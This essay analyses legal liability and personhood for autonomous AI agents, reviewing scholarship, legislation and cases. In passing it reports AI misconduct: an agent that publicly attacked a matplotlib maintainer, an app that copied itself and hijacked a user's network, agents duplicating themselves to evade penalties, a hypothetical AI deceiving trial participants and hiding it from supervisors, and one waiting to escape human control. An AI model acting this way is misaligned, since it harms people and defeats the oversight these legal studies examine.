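Courts can avoid the impossibility by dropping one of the conditions. Strict liability, for example, does not require foresight. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants who caused it together. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine as a precedent for sharing responsibility, and they find that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem also does not depend on human-like ability, since a program that picked the bakery's flour supplier at random, with nobody checking, could score very highly for autonomy.

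### Choices that nobody sees

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask how liability affects people's behaviour, leaving blame aside. Liability can prevent harm only if the person held liable could have acted differently. In their opening story, set in 2030, a man lets an AI app speed up his home internet, tapping "Yes" and declining an offer to see the technical details. The app makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and one of them routes his connection through a defence contractor's network. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door. The threat of prosecution could have led him to refuse the app's help, but it could hardly have led him to stop a decision he never knew about.

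They give several reasons why this situation will be common. People do not fully know an AI agent's goals, because these come from its training text, the rewards it received in training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working. People also cannot predict the smaller decisions it will make to reach those goals. They could monitor it, but that takes a lot of time. If the bakery's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and an employee needs a minute to check each one, the checking takes nearly 17 hours, and the bakery would do better to have the employee order the flour.

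Arbel and colleagues compare this to a world in which a Wal-Mart employee murders people and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. If the company could have screened or supervised its staff better, the law should make it pay. But the employee knew what he was planning and could have prevented the murders simply by not committing them. They conclude that the law needs a way to penalise AI agents themselves as well as the people behind them, and they propose doing so through companies run by AI.

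The comparison is good, but there is an important difference. A developer trains its model, whereas Wal-Mart cannot retrain an employee's character. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that it reinforced paranoid thinking, which nobody had asked it to do. But OpenAI traced the problem to how it had weighted the rewards in training, which a company can change. Users can also limit what an agent may spend or which accounts it may open, or choose a better-tested agent, without watching every decision. Arbel and colleagues would answer that training is still unreliable and that too much supervision defeats the purpose of having an agent. They are probably right that some harms will still occur. That makes liability for people incomplete but still useful, and it doesn't yet show that a penalty aimed at the AI would work better.

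This argument depends on human-like ability more than the others do. Trading programs have long made more decisions than anyone could watch, but their owners know roughly what kinds of actions to expect. An agent that can write, negotiate and code has many more ways to reach its goal, and its owner gains the most by letting it work unsupervised.

Liability can also backfire, because people who may have to pay for what their agents do would rather that nobody could trace the agents back to them. Arbel and colleagues note that starting another copy of an AI is far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a sham company.

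### When nobody can find the owner

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. In another of the paper's examples, people come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep relying on it after its owner is gone. The AI may be useful for a long time and then become harmful because the world around it has changed. Owners can also hide behind anonymous companies, and an agent's code may come from volunteers around the world, none of whom knew what it would be used for.

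Leibo and colleagues think that requiring every AI agent to have a named person or company as its owner would not be enough to ensure accountability. A registered owner can still die or disappear, or may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. A penalized agent might also copy itself and obtain new credentials, as the directors of a failed company sometimes start a new one to escape its debts.

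Leibo and colleagues expect ownerless agents to become common, but their examples are hypothetical. An owner's death is less of a problem than it seems, because property seldom becomes ownerless. It passes to heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state. The agent would still have a legal owner, though the heirs might not know it existed. Somebody also has to run the servers. Leibo and colleagues observe that only a few identifiable companies train the large models on which agents depend, and that these models could reject requests from agents without valid credentials. That restriction would be harder to enforce against an agent running on a downloaded model, and it would not compensate anyone already harmed.

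Even simple software can outlive or escape its owner, as computer viruses have done for decades. But a virus has to run on stolen computing power, whereas an agent with human-like skills could earn money and rent servers like any other customer. Those skills would make the problem worse, mainly because the agent would be harder to notice.

### What happened at matplotlib, and what practitioners say

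A milder case of a missing owner has already occurred. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, one OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog and accounts on two websites, and it presented itself as a specialist in scientific coding, but for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The agent posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

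Nguyen and colleagues use this case to illustrate a broader study of how accountability for AI fails. They drew up a list of failings from 15 academic papers and extended it with 27 interviews. Thirteen of the interviewees worked on the technical side of AI, seven in law, and seven on its social effects and governance. On average they had six years' experience with AI. The final list has 20 failings in nine categories, which fall into three groups:

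| Group | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Too many teams and suppliers share the work; nobody can sanction the AI; the law is unclear or unknown to those it covers |
| Technology | Nobody can trace how the system reached its decision; it works too fast to supervise or changes over time; it cannot understand punishment |
| Attitudes and incentives | People shift the blame; they describe AI as too complex to govern; they put profit first |

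Two of the failings came up only in the interviews. Some interviewees said that nobody can punish an AI. One engineering manager remarked that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Others had never come across the ethical and professional standards that were supposed to guide their work. This second finding is probably the most useful in the study, because training could teach people those standards.

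The evidence has limits. The researchers conducted the interviews for a wider project on AI accountability, so they did not ask about every failing on the list, and they found the interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts. The interviews record what practitioners believe goes wrong and don't measure how often no one is held accountable for a harm. OpenClaw showed signs of 17 of the 20 failings, but a high score is unsurprising because Nguyen and colleagues chose it as an unusually autonomous system.

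The paper looks for conditions under which accountability is impossible "regardless of effort", but most of the conditions it lists do not fit that description. By its own account, a company can fix some of them by deciding who is in charge of what, and a legislature could fix many of the others. It treats only the AI's lack of certain capacities, such as the ability to feel punishment or remorse, as beyond repair. Even then, according to the paper, the law can make people pay regardless of fault. The argument counts much more against holding an AI to account than against holding its operator to account.

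Most of these failings can occur with ordinary software, which also has many suppliers and licences that disclaim liability. But human-like behaviour did make a difference at matplotlib. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. These appeared mainly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog. OpenClaw's standard template encourages this sort of persona by describing each new agent as "becoming someone" and not a chatbot.

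## The case for holding only people and companies answerable

Somebody installed the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, and could presumably have shut it down. Those who want accountability to stay with humans think the law should hold that person answerable, however human the agent seems. *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (Salmon, 2026) reports a debate in which Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, takes this view. He says that however autonomous an AI is, "some human has to be responsible for what it does", or society cannot function. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, replies that societies can choose to recognise an AI as autonomous, and that the old rules will not work forever.

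Lanier overstates his case. Society survives even though nobody answers for a wall that falls down after everyone took reasonable care. It is more plausible that society would work badly if the people who profit from a machine could routinely tell its victims to seek compensation from the machine.

### Legal persons with nobody behind them

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends that milder claim. *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (Bryson, 2018) summarises an article she wrote the year before with two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant. The European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they did. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that a legislature could do this, since the law already treats companies, some religious idols and at least one river as persons.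 They argue that it shouldn't, because people and companies would use AI to escape their own responsibilities, and the harm from that would far outweigh any benefit.

Suppose the bakery could register its van as a legal person and give it $5,000. The van wrecks a conservatory that costs $60,000 to replace. The neighbour sues the van and collects only $5,000. The bakery, which chose the van, sent it out and kept the profits, registers another one. Bryson asks why anyone would reward companies for getting rid of staff by limiting their legal and tax liabilities to the cost of setting up an artificial person. She was glad that the Commission had rejected the idea, which she thought would have exposed Europeans to huge numbers of vehicles serving as shell companies.

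Bryson admits that owners can already do something similar with ordinary companies. She thinks corporate personhood works only to the extent that the people in control suffer when the company does wrong. Courts can sometimes disregard a company's separate legal status and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. With a new kind of legal person, they may have no precedent for doing it. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in the 1980s, and its creditors sued the member states. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Council alone owed the debts and found no rule that let it hold the governments liable.

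AI would make such shells cheaper to create. In a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that owners could split their business among many thinly funded AI entities at almost no cost. A bakery with 40 vans could put each into its own entity with $5,000. The entities would hold $200,000 in total, but a person harmed by one van could claim only that van's $5,000. Zucca adds that many entities would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once, and pooling the risk would not help much.

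This is a strong argument against legal persons with little money. It is weaker against a proposal that requires full insurance, although Zucca's point about shared defects would worry an insurer too.

Bryson also argues that a legal person must be something that penalties can dissuade, and that AI isn't. She imagines a robot fitted with a bomb that goes off if the robot is left alone for five minutes. Being alone would be far worse for the robot than for a human, but the bomb would not give the robot a motive to seek company. The example fits smartphones, to which she compares the robot, better than it fits today's agents, which can take a threat into account when they plan. But the argument about shields doesn't depend on whether AI can be dissuaded, because even if the van feared being scrapped, the bakery would still keep the profits and leave the neighbour with most of the bill.

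This dispute reached the newspapers in June 2026. Javier Milei, Argentina's president, proposed companies that AI could own and run without any human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that prison, the ultimate deterrent for a human executive, would not deter a machine. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), Milei answered that legal personhood would make AI agents easier to govern, because the authorities could monitor them, fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He has a point about agents that nobody owns, but when an agent has an owner, the authorities can already fine the owner and order the agent switched off.

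### Who pressed the button

Calderonio defends the rule differently, by denying that machines perform actions at all. He gives the example of robots in a car factory. However cleverly they redesign a car, he thinks they are only executing the input they received when somebody pressed the start button.

People respond to outside triggers too, but Calderonio argues that a person whose alarm goes off can stay in bed, whereas the factory, once its button is pressed, can only finish the car or fail. A programmer could add a line of code that made the factory refuse orders at random, but Calderonio thinks the refusal would express the programmer's will, not the factory's.

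Calderonio also denies that people delegate work to AI as they delegate it to employees. Delegation moves responsibility to the person given the task because that person accepts it. If someone is forced to do the task, the responsibility stays with whoever forced them. A program cannot refuse, so he thinks starting one is closer to forcing someone. He adds that an AI is unlike a child who grows up and leaves its parents' control, because the AI will always need somebody to activate it and give it an input.

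He then applies this to Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon, where Sparrow had concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed. The commander chose to switch the weapon on, knowing that it would select targets itself and might make mistakes. According to Calderonio, that choice was the last relevant act of human will, and the commander can be blamed for it.

The argument is weaker for agents that run for a long time. An agent might restart itself every morning, read its email and launch copies of itself, years after anyone started it. Calderonio says that humans still control such an agent, but a person can start something without controlling it later. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest has no control over the fire an hour later, but is still responsible for it because they knew the risk when they lit it. So Calderonio may be right about responsibility even if he is wrong about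 control, and his view of responsibility doesn't depend on his more ambitious suggestion that perhaps only living things can act.

The start button also doesn't identify the right person, since the one who presses it may be a junior employee following instructions. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has a better method, which The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes. He would trace a harm through five layers of human choices. Applied to the van, the questions would be:

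- what goal the developer set, such as fast deliveries;
- how the developer trained the van, perhaps mostly in clear weather;
- where the bakery used it, and with what safeguards;
- what the employee told it to do that morning;
- whether anybody acted on earlier reports of near misses.

Hilbert believes his framework works without deciding whether the machine thinks. It is a proposal that no court has tested, and it won't always identify someone at fault, because every choice on the list might have been reasonable. But it finds many more candidates than looking for whoever was nearest to the harm.

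### Rights as a loss of control

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose legal personhood for AI on broader grounds. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of AI. They distinguish between treating an AI as a natural person, like a human being, and making it a juristic person, like a company, for convenience. They think the first would require a unified and lasting consciousness that current systems lack.

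Their legal argument is mainly about the convenient route. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that rights exist to free their holders from control, so any right given to an AI reduces human control over it. People also see an AI as a person much more readily than a company, and an AI can argue for its own rights. Hoel expects some AI systems to use whatever rights they get to press for more. The result would be absurd if they gained the right to vote, because AI systems can be copied and could soon outnumber human voters.

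Companies could give AI a shortcut to legal rights. Over several centuries they have acquired many of the rights of people, including the right in the United States to spend money on elections. Hoel thinks an AI that ran a company with no human above it would in effect inherit those rights. A bill due before Delaware's legislature in January 2027 would allow such an arrangement, according to Fasken's *Le Delaware Fait Un Pas Vers La « Société D'IA »* (2026). Strictly speaking, the rights would belong to the company, just as a human chief executive doesn't own her employer's property, but this would make little practical difference if nobody could overrule the AI.

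*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) also treats corporate rights as the closest legal analogy to robot rights, and denies that machines are the kind of thing that can hold rights. Some AI companies already rely on speech rights when people sue them over what their chatbots said. After the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company invoked the First Amendment's protection of speech. Schneier (2026) points out in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that, in the same document, the company argued that it offered ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. A company that can use both arguments has the benefits of a speaker without a speaker's responsibility for what is said. Rights for the chatbot itself could well give such companies a third argument.

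Still, giving AI some legal rights may be less likely to lead to further rights than Hoel fears. Companies have owned property for centuries without getting the vote, and American courts still refuse them the privilege against self-incrimination. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even an AI with the fundamental rights of a natural person could lawfully be fitted with an off-switch. American law regularly balances one right against another, and switching a system off while saving its state is reversible, unlike deleting it. This argument answers the claim that rights would make AI impossible to stop, but it doesn't show that rights would help anyone an AI had harmed.

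Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that their decisions be readable by humans in court, so that no one can use an AI to avoid liability. They also want developers to build AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying it personhood would not be unjust. Registration would have helped in the matplotlib case, where the whole difficulty was finding the operator. Readable decisions are harder to achieve. A developer can log what an agent saw and did, which Bryson also recommends, comparing such logs to a company's account books. But the logs may not show accurately why the agent acted, because the reasons an AI gives may be false.

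### What legislatures have done

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood in 2022. The governor signed it on 31 March and it took effect on 1 July, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It does not affect companies and other bodies that Idaho already recognised as legal persons when the law took effect.

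The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. The ban also applies to plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Code defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of an individual or another kind of person, so the ban covers both human and corporate personhood. It is less clear whether it would cover a status with obligations but no rights.

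*Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that legislators in both states thought personhood belonged only to *Homo sapiens* and that extending it would dilute human rights. These beliefs motivated the bans more than worries about who pays for accidents did. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for the legal rights of animals, sued Utah over its ban in January 2025, arguing that the constitution does not let a legislature dictate legal conclusions to the courts.

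Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibited AI personhood in 2026, and legislators have also proposed bans in Oklahoma, Missouri, Ohio and Kentucky. The Idaho and Utah laws would not obviously stop an AI from running an ordinary company, since the legal person would be the company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would address that gap by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or managers.

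A ban on AI personhood prevents the AI from being sued but doesn't make anyone else liable. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with liability more directly by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In California, the law would therefore bar the argument that Air Canada seemed to make about its chatbot.

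AB 316 keeps people and companies accountable without making the rules any stricter. The victim still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A bakery that can't plead that its van acted by itself can still plead that nobody could have predicted what the van did, which in practice may be nearly the same argument.

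### Whether a human-like machine draws blame away from people

Defenders of the rule fear that the more human AI seems, the more readily people will blame it and forget its maker. The psychologist Minjoo Joo tested this in three studies published in 2024, using descriptions of AI wrongdoing inspired by real cases. In one study, Joo measured how much of a human-like mind participants already saw in the AI. In the other two, Joo varied this, for example by giving the AI a name and a hobby. Participants who saw more of a human-like mind in the AI blamed it more.

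Joo's participants assigned the company a smaller share of the blame for a more human-like AI when they had to divide the blame among everyone involved. This is partly arithmetic, because a larger share for the AI leaves less for the others. When participants rated each party separately, making the AI more human-like did not reduce the company's blame. The studies therefore give much stronger support to the claim that human-like AI attracts blame than to the claim that it makes people excuse the company.

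The arithmetic could matter in court, however. Juries often have to divide fault into percentages, and in some places each defendant pays only its own share. If the van were a defendant and a jury gave it 30% of the fault for the $60,000 conservatory, the neighbour could be left $18,000 short. Keeping the van off the list of defendants avoids this. But Joo's participants read short descriptions, and jurors who spend days hearing evidence about a company's decisions may well divide the blame differently.

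### When the nearest person takes the blame

Insisting that a human be held accountable can also lead to blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator of an automated system who may absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that automation had also made it harder for them to cope, and that they still received most of the blame.

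A similar pattern followed a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving tests. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she could have braked, but she had not designed the software or decided to rely on one person, who was likely to get bored, to monitor it.

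Elish's evidence consists of case studies, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee fairness. Hoel and Aguirre's demand for human control could even make matters worse if companies responded by hiring low-paid staff to sit beside a machine and take the blame for it.

Bryson requires the accountable human to be the one who controls the machine's behaviour, so punishing a safety driver for decisions that engineers and managers made breaks her version of the rule. Civil law already avoids some of this unfairness, since an employer generally pays for an employee's carelessness and can also be liable for its own bad design. Criminal law has no equally simple remedy. Prosecutors find it much easier to prove that a driver looked at a screen than that a company's whole approach to safety was reckless.

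### When nobody can be found, or nobody can pay

The rule is harder to apply when an agent's owner has died, is hiding or has no money. Its defenders can fairly reply that making the agent a legal person would not create any money. A van that is a legal person has only what it has been given or has earned, and if the bakery cannot afford to pay for the conservatory, its van probably cannot either. Legislatures have dealt with poor defendants without making their property a legal person. Most places require drivers to carry insurance, and many have a fund for the victims of uninsured or untraced drivers. Insurers are companies, so the same arrangement for AI would fit the existing rule.

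The reply is weaker for an agent that has earned substantial money and has no traceable owner, but even then the agent may not need to be made a legal person. Courts can hear suits against goods whose owner is missing, and a legislature could similarly let them seize an agent's bank balance to compensate the people it harmed. If the agent kept its money in a cryptocurrency account and alone held the key, the court might recover nothing, but making the agent a legal person would not give the court access to the account either.

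## The case for stricter liability on developers and users

Even under California's AB 316, a victim has to prove carelessness or a defect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this lets AI developers off too easily. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released a powerful system that nobody fully understood. The developer could escape liability even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

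Weil and several other scholars want people and companies to remain the only ones liable, but under stricter rules. Some would change what counts as fault, while Weil would hold developers liable even when they were careful.

### Objective standards for machines without intentions

An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation has to prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If a chatbot falsely claims that she committed crimes, there may be no person who knew the claim was false. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could avoid many kinds of liability because AI programs lack intentions.

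They propose two remedies. Where necessary, a court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where liability normally depends on what a person knew or intended, a court could instead consider whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. People already held to a higher standard would be held to the same standard when they use AI. In general, nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing an employee with software, so a firm that used AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser.

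In the politician's case, Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a language model does not research a story before writing it. The developer would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test the model's output, and update the model as problems appear. Users would have to check the list of crimes before publishing it.

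Holding developers liable for careless design would make them liable where human writers are not. A columnist who makes an honest but careless mistake about a senator has a good defence if sued, but the developer of a carelessly designed chatbot would not. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law protects careless speakers because fear of lawsuits would silence people, and a program has no such fear. But developers do fear lawsuits, and might make a chatbot refuse all questions about politicians, including those it could answer correctly.

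Ayres and Balkin place every duty on people and companies, so Desai and Riedl's objection that software is not a legal agent matters little here. Ayres and Balkin's argument could weaken if an AGI had human-like intentions, because they say only that the AI programs "we currently have" lack them. Courts would then have less reason to ignore the machine's intentions. Even so, a victim would probably find it easier to prove careless design than to prove what the machine intended.

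### Evidence of fault inside the machine

Someone who sues a developer for carelessness needs evidence, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests looking for it in the AI itself. The goals the developer trained the system to pursue are evidence of intent. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection would suggest that the developer meant it to infringe copyright, whereas a vaguer goal, such as keeping users engaged at all costs, might show only recklessness or negligence. The harms the system could predict are evidence of what its developer should have foreseen. If the delivery van's logs record a prediction that it would clip the wall, its maker can hardly claim that the accident was unforeseeable.

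A system's safeguards are evidence of care. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a van has a 2% chance each year of destroying a $5,000 wall, the expected loss is $100 a year, so it is careless to leave out a sensor that would prevent this for $40 a year.

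Mukherjee and Chang would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing unlawful, and nobody can sue the agents. The graph would help a court trace the copying to choices people made, such as letting the agent create others without limits.

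This seems useful, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Training rewards can produce behaviour the developer never wanted, as with the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, so the rewards may be evidence of carelessness but not of intent. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat a developer as knowing about risks described in the training data. Data taken from much of the internet describes nearly every way of hurting people, so on this view a developer could foresee almost any harm. Risk warnings in a system's logs are better evidence because they concern a particular action. But if courts rely on logs, developers will have a reason to keep fewer, so the law would also have to require developers to keep them.

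Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar approach in *The Phantom Agent*. They list factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They think this serves the practical purposes of AI personhood without making the AI a person.

### What a firm will spend on care

A victim can't win a negligence claim if everyone was careful. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for training and releasing the most advanced AI. Weil puts these activities in the same category as blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, which already carry strict liability because they are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. He adds that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new safety measures, whereas negligence law requires only well-established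 ones.

Strict liability also has a weakness, which is that a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a firm worth $200 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm is judgment-proof beyond $200 billion, meaning it has nothing left to pay with, so its expected payment is at most $200 million.

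Now suppose that a safeguard would remove the risk entirely. Society gains if the safeguard costs anything less than $1 billion. If the firm cares only about its legal costs, what it will pay depends on the rule:

| Rule | Most the firm would pay for the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts don't yet expect the safeguard | Nothing |
| Negligence, if courts expect it | $200 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million |
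| Strict liability plus $50 billion of compulsory insurance | $250 million |
| Strict liability plus Weil's punitive damages | Up to $1 billion |

Strict liability therefore works better than negligence only when a safeguard is too new for courts to expect it. That will often be true of advanced AI, but the firm would not buy a $500 million safeguard under either rule.

Insurance helps a little. An insurer that covered the first $50 billion would charge at least $50 million for the risk. The firm could save that money by installing the safeguard, as long as the insurer noticed and cut the premium. Raising the total to $1 billion would take $800 billion of cover, which no insurer could plausibly sell.

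Insurance also makes a firm that underestimates its own risks pay a premium before anything goes wrong. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A firm could not release a model unless it bought the insurance or showed that it had enough capital of its own. Trout (2025) suggests a mandate that focuses on catastrophic risks and encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual, which its policyholders own. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers that a firm owns to insure itself. This makes sense because a captive has little reason to be stricter than its owner.

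### Making firms pay for near misses

Nobody can collect $1 trillion from a bankrupt firm, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no courts left. Weil would therefore make the firm pay earlier, by having courts award punitive damages on top of compensation when its AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI that runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million altogether. A jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

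Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one victim's share, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

Here *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *CP* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is all the compensable harm the firm could have expected to cause. *EP* measures how much precautions against this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms. Without *EP* and *EA*, a firm might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits but do nothing about the catastrophic risk.

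*CT* must be the harm expected in advance. The $2 billion award in the drug trial is right only if the scandal was certain to happen. If it had a one in ten chance, the firm could have expected to pay only $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion. The formula gives this result if *CT* is $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million. But Weil says that estimating *CT* means working out how much harm the system has actually done. That would make *CT* $10 million and the award $2 billion, which is too low.

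Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare, as the example of the $200 billion firm shows. Punitive damages must add $800 million to the firm's expected payout. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, such a model will have one near miss on average, and an award of $800 million is enough. If there are only ten, the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100 and the award has to be $80 billion. If near misses are no more common than catastrophes, the award has to be $800 billion, which the firm cannot pay. The remedy may also be weakest for the systems that worry Weil most because, as he points out, an AI with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to break free of human control.

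Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts generally award them only for malice or recklessness and, as Weil admits in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, have never based an award on a catastrophe that did not happen. He thinks such awards are more likely to come through legislation. A legislature can drop the requirement of malice, but it would still be bound by the constitution. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensation.

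### Bills in the US Congress

The proposals before the U.S. Congress are milder than Weil's. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can already sue the maker. The bill defines AI broadly enough to cover much ordinary software, so no court would have to decide whether AGI existed.

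The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking promises about a product. It would also make them strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if they had taken all possible care. It counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design, so a developer could not easily blame them on the machine. But the victim would still have to prove a defect, which Weil's rule for abnormally dangerous activities would not require.

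A business that used the AI as its developer intended would usually not be liable, but it could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or out of reach of the courts. The neighbour could then sue the bakery over the van, but this would help her only if the bakery had money or insurance.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, covers hacking by AI agents. Federal law already forbids people to break into computers intentionally, but an agent may break into one to finish a task without anyone at the company intending it. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking, and developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable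 safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges, and Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to risk prison.

Under the developer's test, liability would often depend on the safeguards, since a company that tests a capable agent will usually find out that it can hack. The operator's test is less clear, because software cannot be reckless in the legal sense. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, a bakery that switched off its agent's safeguards would face liability, and one that used a reputable agent as instructed probably would not.

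Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had called for more the day before the announcement, telling a Senate hearing that Congress should make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). A week after the announcement, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

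### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Makers are strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

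Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. This partly answers Matthias's worry about the self-adjusting lift, because a maker can't assume that its responsibility ends when the product leaves the factory. But a maker can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and some surprising AI behaviour might qualify. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by companies, so it could help the neighbour with her wall but not a bakery whose agent had emptied its bank account.

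The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over carelessness by letting courts presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over carelessness therefore still depend on each country's law.

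### Contracts that pass the cost to customers

Providers can use contracts to undo some of the effect of stricter rules. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The "solely responsible" clause that Dickinson Wright describes goes further.

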